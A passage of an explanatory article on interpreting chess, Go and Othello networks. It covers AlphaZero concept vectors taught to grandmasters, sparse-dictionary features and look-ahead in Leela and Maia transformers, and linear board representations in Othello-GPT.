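minimise |v1| + |v2| + ... + |vm|

such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

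Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line. Minimising the sum keeps most weights at zero. The inequalities need some margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy them all.

Take a layer with only three activations, a margin of 1 and these invented values:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | v·z, preferred | v·z, rejected |
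|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 5) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | 5 | 4 |

The solution is v = (1, 1, 0). Neither of the first two activations is higher in the preferred line at both steps, but their sum is. The third activation is the same in both lines, so its weight is zero.

A plan can also aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which gives v more inequalities to satisfy.

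A direction that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept. Ten steps compared with five rejected lines would give 50 inequalities, while the layer the researchers used most has 16,384 activations. With so many more weights than inequalities, some direction will almost always separate the lines, even if it means nothing in any other position.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

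The researchers generated many candidate concepts and discarded nearly all of them. They took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing positions where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This directed the search toward knowledge AlphaZero acquired late in training.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. For this they needed prototypes, other positions in which the same v separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero whose favourite move matched the final version's in less than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest, using the score

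overlap = share of test positions where student and teacher prefer the same move

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student performed as well on the test prototypes as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

That is good evidence that the prototypes contain something learnable. It is weaker evidence that each set teaches a separate concept, because students trained on prototypes did better even on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may just be unusually instructive examples of strong chess.

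The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. They then measured how well k directions from each set could reproduce v:

novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

For instance, errors of 0.40 and 0.30 give a novelty of 0.10. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k tested.

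The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here because the score depends on the positions that occur in grandmasters' games. An idea could pass as novel if grandmasters understand it but rarely reach positions where it works. The broader evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge humans lack has a similar limitation. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. Schut and colleagues point out that the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were not more varied by the same measure (728 against 730), but the extra 412 directions might still reflect unfamiliar arrangements of pieces rather than unfamiliar ideas.

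Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero's choice of move depends on v. That would take an intervention on the activations along v.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the study, a grandmaster playing White developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. White seems to have gained nothing, and Black has an extra pawn move.

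But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. Four moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6 by the traditional values, and calmly continues developing. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

This comparison explains why the bishop move works in this position, but not what v measures. A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position.

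Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess. They acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples have in common.

### The study with grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two grandmasters had the same set. The study had three phases:

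1. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. They never explained or labelled the concepts for the grandmasters. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
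|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which does not match the puzzle counts.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For the concept with the bishop move, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two.

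The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but this figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. If eight concepts gained whole puzzles, two lost some and the net gain was 11, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. At that minimum, the average gain is still 2.7 times its standard error, so there was probably a real improvement, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than it would be with the published figure.

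The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", and praised one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found the positions very complicated. Because these remarks are about moves and plans on particular boards, they support the claim that AlphaZero's play was surprising and instructive, but not that the players recognised a single idea common to four puzzles.

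### What else could have raised the scores

The grandmaster study had no control group, although the student networks had a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from something other than the concepts. They had practised on the puzzles in the first phase, and they had seen that natural-looking moves were often wrong, which might have encouraged them to look for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas routinely. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty, and describe the study as a proof of concept.

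Since answers were scored against AlphaZero's move, a grandmaster could also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style. In a fairer test, each player would study prototypes for one group of concepts and, for another group, equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games. The player would then be tested on both groups of concepts. If the scores rose equally, the directions would have helped only by supplying good examples.

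Experience in Go suggests that people can learn a lot from good moves alone, without anyone extracting concepts from a network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players broke away from traditional strategies. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depended on other parts in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It found that professionals now leave more of these connected situations unresolved, as Go programs do.

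The timing only partly supports an effect of AI. The measure was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to an older generation of Go programs, but there is no comparison group of similar professionals who never studied with a computer.

How people see the moves also seems to matter. Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) describes a 12-week experiment with 216 chess-club members, who trained at home online against an engine adjusted to their level. The software alerted all of them to critical positions where a best move existed. According to Poulidis's *Research platform overview*, one group could also ask it to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that this group improved by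 30%, while the group with only the automatic alerts improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who could ask for moves knew they relied on the help too much but used it more and more.

The grandmasters had to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's, so their training was closer to the more successful arrangement. The club experiment taught general play, so it doesn't show whether concept directions are useful. But it does show that a control group in a study like the grandmasters' would need to see moves of the same quality, presented in the same way.

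### Whether a teachable concept needs a name

Nobody in the grandmaster study described a concept in words that another player could apply. The method produces a direction and a set of puzzles, but no written description. Schut and colleagues tried to relate the direction behind the bishop move to familiar quantities, and found links with Stockfish's term for space and with recaptures. These links hint at the concept but don't define it. Schut and colleagues argue that words inevitably make a new idea resemble old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

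A player can use an idea without naming it, as backgammon players did when they gave up slotting because of TD-Gammon's moves. That may be enough for someone who wants to play better.

Teaching a concept through examples is not enough for someone who wants to know what an evaluation function measures. With a named feature such as Samuel's KCENT, a reader can calculate its value on any board, including boards where it is zero, and check whether the name is wrong. A grandmaster who has learned from examples can offer only a move, which may be right for reasons unrelated to the concept vector v. The final puzzles were also all prototypes, so they could not show whether the players knew when the concept does *not* apply.

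Researchers could test whether grandmasters have learned a concept without asking them to name it. After training on two concepts, a grandmaster could sort new positions into those that illustrate the first, the second or neither. If several players agreed with each other and with the values of v·z, they would have learned to recognise what v measures, even if none of them could describe it. That would come close to making the concept human-readable, although other people could learn it only from examples.

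Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with the description. They had language models propose "motifs", each a short program that returns true or false for any position. The best motifs were true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, their method selects motifs that are true after the preferred move but not after the other.

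They scored each motif on 24 new positions. Eight came after the better move and kept its advantage, eight came after the worse move, and eight came after the better move and a later mistake that lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The last group exposes motifs that only seem to explain the choice. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones in one case, but it was still true after the advantage had disappeared.

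The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, averaged 29.6% with this method and 3.1% when asked directly for motifs. Both scores are low. Answering at random for every position would average about 35%. However, real motifs tend to have the same answer on similar boards, and random answers that were the same within each group of similar boards would average only 12.5%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices between the two methods. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the preference could be due to chance.

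Groups of ten motifs also worked as features in a weighted sum, much like Samuel's polynomial. Higher-scoring groups matched Stockfish's choice of the better line more often. But Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A motif could be clear, accurate and useful to a player without matching anything in Stockfish's network.

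## Features and look-ahead inside chess transformers

Press and Golubev could write their motifs without looking inside the engine. Other researchers begin with a network's activations, split them into many learned features, and then try to name those features. Much of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Chess transformers are easier to examine than most because each square of the board can have its own list of activations.

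### One list of activations for every square

Recent Leela networks treat the 64 squares as 64 "tokens", much as a language model treats pieces of text. Each square has a list of about a thousand numbers, and every layer updates all 64 lists in two steps. In the first step, attention moves information between squares. For square i, one attention head calculates

output(i) = a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + ... + a(i,64)·v(64)

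Here v(j) is the information that the head takes from square j. The weights a(i,j) depend on the lists for the two squares, and for each square i they add up to 1. If a(h7,d3) is 0.9, h7 receives mostly information from d3, so a bishop on d3 can affect h7 in a single layer. In AlphaZero, the same information had to pass through several layers to get from d3 to h7. In the second step, the feed-forward part, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each square's list separately.

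Maia is a family of networks from the University of Toronto that predict the move a human would play, including mistakes, given the players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the square-by-square design that Maia-3 shares with a recent Leela network. Maia-3 predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time.

Like AlphaZero, these networks have a policy output and a value output. The policy's score for a move depends only on the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Most of the experiments below measured the policy. The value output is computed from the same layers, so it could use any feature found there, but a feature that changes a move's probability doesn't necessarily change the evaluation.

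### Why single hidden units are hard to label

A network can represent more properties than it has hidden units, provided that few of the properties occur together. Researchers call this superposition. Here is an invented case with two units and three properties:

| Property | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned knight | 1 | 0 |
| Fork | 0 | 1 |
| Passed pawn | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A passed pawn of strength 5 gives the activations (3, 4). Unit 1 is high both in positions with pinned knights and in positions with passed pawns, so no single label fits it.

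A sparse dictionary tries to recover the three properties from the two units. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, has the form

f = max(0, E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + d

The list x holds the activations, and f holds the strengths of the dictionary's features, usually many more than there are units. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D and the constants e and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)

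The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. With the three directions from the table, the dictionary can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 5 times "passed pawn", or as 3 times "pinned knight" plus 4 times "fork". If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the reconstruction that uses only "passed pawn".

The dictionary can also identify the wrong features. A position with a pinned knight of strength 3 and a fork of strength 4 has the same activations, (3, 4), so the dictionary would indicate a passed pawn there too. The method depends on such coincidences being rare.

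A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature describes a step in the network's computation, because it responds to a pattern in the input and adds a direction to the output. A designer can also keep only the K strongest features instead of using the penalty. If K is 1 and the transcoder compares (3, 4) with the three directions above, the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5, so it keeps only "passed pawn". If that feature adds (0, 2) per unit of strength, the predicted output is (0, 10). If the real output is (0.5, 9.5), the squared error is 0.5.

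### Named features in a Leela network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) decomposes BT4, a 15-layer Leela network. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of a set of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mates in five. The researchers fitted a transcoder to each feed-forward part and a similar dictionary to each attention part. A feature in the attention dictionary carries a single number between squares, so a reader can see which squares it came from. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, with 30 active on any square, for a total of 491,520 features across the network.

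To name a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule for when it should be active, and checked the rule by program. They counted a feature as active if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. They published these scores for 21 features, including the following:

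| Rule for the active squares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| The network's favourite move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The player's pawn can capture an enemy piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The player's bishop can reach this square (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The enemy queen threatens mate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
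| The square has the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The labels fit the simple features well but the tactical features less well. When the mate-threat feature is active, its label is wrong a third of the time, and the feature is inactive on nine out of ten squares where the label applies. Lin and colleagues think the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do, so one feature covers only certain kinds of mate threat. That is plausible, but it would make "mate threat" too broad a label, and nobody has yet defined a narrower one.

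Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent the active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary hidden units 2.05. The players saw the attention features without the squares the information came from, which probably lowered that score. These ratings are good evidence that dictionary features are easier for people to read than hidden units, but the rule tests are better evidence for the labels.

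### One traced decision

Lin and colleagues then followed one decision through the network. White can give mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%.

To test what the features did, the researchers changed them and ran the rest of the network:

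h′ = h + α·(strength of the feature)·(its direction)

Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution from the activations h, and setting it to −2 reverses it.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three "bishop can reach" features | 23.4% |
| Reverse the contributions of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "enemy rook covers this square" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
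| Remove the feature "own pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The rook result is the most convincing. If the feature's label is correct, copying the feature to h7 should make the queen's capture look unsafe, and the probability of that capture did fall by two-thirds. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 also dropped to zero.

The bishop result is weaker. Cutting the link had only a small effect, which the researchers attribute to the network carrying the same information in several layers. They saw a large effect when they reversed the features, but that may produce activations that no real position would cause. The three features do point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

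The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet removing its feature had almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself. This strongly supports the label "own pawn". Lin and colleagues also argue that the network gives too much weight to defence, so it is less likely to move the queen on h3 because the pawn protects her. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Removing the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37%, but reversing the exchange feature directly raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature.

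They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the features in the combined set, or 13.7% when they started from the same square. Samuel's polynomial applied one list of terms to every move, whereas BT4 seems to use a largely separate set of features for each candidate. Understanding why it ranks one move highly may therefore explain little about how it evaluates the other.

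### An unselected sample from Maia-3

Lin and colleagues chose which features to publish, so their results don't show what share of a dictionary's features a person can name. Monroe and colleagues provide a better sample. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3 and annotated the first 20 features from each layer. Feature order is arbitrary, so the sample is close to random, and it covers about 0.5% of the dictionary's 8,192 features.

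The paper includes notes on 38 of the 40 features. Thirty-one of these have a description, such as "Enemy knight pinned by the active player's bishop" or a square where the player's knight could give check. The other seven have notes such as "Not interpretable". Two of the 31 descriptions list unrelated alternatives, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn, so these two features, like ordinary hidden units, seem to respond to unrelated things.

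If the sample is representative, a person could offer some label for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the features in these two layers. The share may be lower in other layers, since Monroe and colleagues chose these two partly because early checks suggested they were the easiest to interpret. The labels are also based only on the positions that activated each feature most strongly. Monroe and colleagues didn't check the labels with rules or change any feature to see whether Maia-3's move changed.

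The researchers could make no sense of some features from a collection of whole positions, but understood them once they could see which square was active.

### Look-ahead in Leela

A feature such as "enemy knight here" describes the current board. Shannon left captures and checks to the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network can do some of the search internally. They studied an earlier Leela network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and used only its policy output.

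The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles in which one move wins. They discarded the puzzles that Leela failed to solve and those that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. About 22,500 remained. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. The mate is the third move, counting each side's turn as one move.

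If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's arrival on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then reran it on the original board with the activations of a single square at a single layer replaced by those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If the correct move becomes much less likely, that square held information Leela's choice depended on.

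They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square where the first move ends and any square they had altered.

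In the example, the altered square matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from h4 back to g6. Jenner and colleagues set only the weight for that link to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had much less effect.

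They also found that 78 of the 360 attention heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. These heads could help the network work out what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, but the two interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only on hard puzzles that Leela solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The researchers are unsure why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered so little, since looking ahead requires considering that reply.

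In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position. Lin and colleagues traced BT4's computation on a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate. A group of rook-attack features was active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carried information from there to g6. The dictionary gave readable names to parts of a calculation that Jenner and colleagues had located only by square and layer.

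### Correct moves that later layers override

The network may find a move through look-ahead and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* extracts a move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, by removing everything the later layers would have added and passing the result to the policy output. Choosing moves from layer 5 gave a playing strength of about 990 Elo, compared with about 1080 for layer 10 and about 2270 for the full network.

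In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68% of them.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The square where the third move ends was again unusually important, and cutting the same link in layer 12 had a similar effect. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward sublayer, which means that much of the shift away from it happens in that final step.

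To find out what pushed the correct move down, the researchers measured how each layer's choice of moves would change a known concept. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten terms and the formula

preference = sum over moves of (probability of the move) × (concept after the move − concept now)

Suppose a layer assigns 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is the weighted average, 0.7×10 − 0.3×20 = 1 hundredth of a pawn. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

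The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129, while random changes helped much less. The researchers conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the correct solution.

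The intervention supports this, but it also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those puzzles, no layer had produced a correct move that a preference for safety could override. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks, so a general push toward aggressive moves would help in both cases. It's therefore unclear how much of the 71.7% comes from undoing a specific override.

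In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's evaluation function, its value output, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move. A program that tried both moves and compared the values would usually have found the solution. Studying the policy alone would therefore understate how well the network judges these positions.

### The same network at different skill settings

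Because Maia takes ratings as an input, a researcher can make it play like a beginner or a strong player without changing any weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports what happens inside a version of Maia-3 with eight layers and 16 attention heads in each. The experiment removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. The average depth of the heads that matter is

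depth = (sum of layer × total effect of that layer's heads) / (sum of all effects)

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the depth is (2×3 + 6×1)/4 = 3. If the total effect in layer 6 rises to 3 while that in layer 2 stays the same, the depth is 4.

The tested moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. The depth rose at each of the 18 steps from the lowest rating to the highest, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, while their probability fell, so greater confidence in a good move can't be the whole explanation.

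Much of the change for knight forks resembles the example above. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold, reaching 30% of the total effect. The layer-5 head seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it along with another piece. The removals show that this head matters for forks, but the description of what it does is based on its attention weights, and nobody has tested it separately. The main experiments also used only one size of Maia-3. Even so, they suggest that a map of where a network calculates something at one setting may be wrong at another.

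In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether a low rating removes chess knowledge or changes how the network uses it. They studied Maia-2, an older transformer whose tokens don't correspond to squares, on over a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating.

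The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2 and amplified the features most closely associated with each concept. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of positions where Maia-2 chose the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Retraining just the last layer raised it to 82.8%. The comparison with random features makes this one of the better tests of dictionary labels in chess, because the researchers selected features for their match to a concept and saw the expected improvement on new positions. The test shows that the features can influence a move, but not how much they normally do, since the researchers had amplified them and tuned the strength for each concept and rating.

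### How much of the play the named features explain

The published figures limit the possible answers to this question but don't settle it. Lin and colleagues report that each of their dictionaries explains over 60% of the variation in the output it imitates. For some middle attention layers the figure is not far above 60%, so the dictionaries miss a considerable part of what those layers do. The figures also cover all 491,520 features, only 21 of which have published rule tests. Interventions have tested only a handful of features, mostly in the position with the queen capture on h7.

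A single position can have up to 57,600 nonzero feature activations (30 per square in each of 30 dictionaries). To trace the mating move, Lin and colleagues kept the 200 with the largest effects. This ranking finds the most important ones but doesn't measure the combined effect of the rest.

Monroe and colleagues report a much smaller reconstruction error, 1.6%, for their two layers of Maia-3, but their dictionary may need far more features to achieve it. If its reported sparsity of 0.90 means that 90% of the features are zero, around 800 are active on each square, compared with 30 in BT4. A person would then have to read a much longer description to get the extra accuracy. A second dictionary trained on the same network might also not contain the same features.

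A direct test would replace the network's layers with their dictionaries, delete every unnamed feature, and count how often the network still chooses the same move. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Monroe and colleagues report such a test. Applying it to the value output would show how much of the evaluation is readable.

So far, only two of the tested features in BT4 refer to the evaluation. Both are in the last layer, and according to their rules, they are active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8 or below −0.8. The rules have precisions of 90% and 83%. These features are easy to read, but they only repeat the network's evaluation and don't show which properties of the position led to it.

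## Othello-GPT and language models, where no list of features is given

Because Lin and colleagues knew the position on the board, they could use a program to check a label such as "enemy knight" square by square. A language model receives only text, and nobody has a complete list of the facts it ought to represent. Othello-GPT falls between these two cases. It is a small language model that receives the moves of an Othello game in place of words, and it never receives the board. Researchers can work out the board from the moves and compare it with what they find in the network.

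Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win, so it has no evaluation function. The experiments therefore show whether people can read its features, but not how a model evaluates a position.

### A board that the network never receives

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled from the start. The input is the squares played so far, in order, and the output is a probability for each possible next square. Nothing in the input shows that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that a move can flip them.

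After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began on c5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

The legal moves depend on who owns each disc, so Li and colleagues tried to read the board from the activations. For every square, a probe had to answer "black", "white" or "empty". These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

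| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A flexible probe can sometimes work out an answer that the network never calculated. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, so training must have added most of what the probe found in the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

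They then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed the board with one disc flipped, then let the network continue. If the new board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal move also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which makes 0.12 about one illegal move in every 17 cases.

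The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Because the network can't have memorised moves for those boards, this result is strong evidence that it chooses moves using something like an internal board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled the discs "mine" (the current player's) and "yours" (the opponent's) instead of "black" and "white". The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

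The change matters because the two players take turns. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. Let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's:

| Turn | t | Owner | r | Colour (r·t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | Black (+1) |
| Black | +1 | Theirs | −1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Theirs | −1 | Black (+1) |

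A linear probe for colour would need a weighted sum a·r + b·t + c that is higher in both "black" rows than in both "white" rows. But the sums in the black rows are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, and the sums in the white rows also add up to 2c. So no choice of weights can make both black rows higher than both white rows. A probe with hidden units can calculate the product r·t, so the nonlinear probe succeeded by converting the network's encoding into the researchers' black and white labels.

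The old linear scores fit this explanation. A game starts with four discs and gains one per move, so over 59 moves an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right 73% of the time. The linear probes for black and white reached 75% to 80%, so they probably detected which squares were occupied but little about the colour of the discs on them.

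With the right words, the intervention also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one direction to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + α·(direction for "mine" on that square)

This gave 0.10 errors per case, about as few as the step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when nothing was changed.

The network seemed harder to read than it was because the researchers had probed for whether discs were black or white. People usually describe an Othello board by colour, but the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and the opponent's. A low probe score for a chess concept could likewise result from describing the concept differently from how the network represents it, and researchers could not tell this from the score alone.

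Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected feature. A linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with a score of 97 out of 100. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board where that disc had not flipped. The effect is clear but weaker than the one for ownership.

Researchers have since used these findings to describe smaller parts of the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits decision trees to hidden units, much as Quinlan and Shapiro fitted them to endgames. It checks that the trees use relevant facts by comparing them with probes for the owner of a square, flipped discs and the square just played.

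### What the board leaves unexplained

If the network always computed the board first and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often became readable first, and increasingly so as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut based mainly on which squares are empty may be enough. But the board still affected the output, since changing a disc's owner in late positions gave only 0.11 errors. The network may use more than one method at once.

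Part of the board is also easy to predict without calculating flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that records which player used each square and how long ago, but leaves every disc in its original colour. Only accuracy above this baseline counts as evidence that the network calculates flips. The paper finds that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs".

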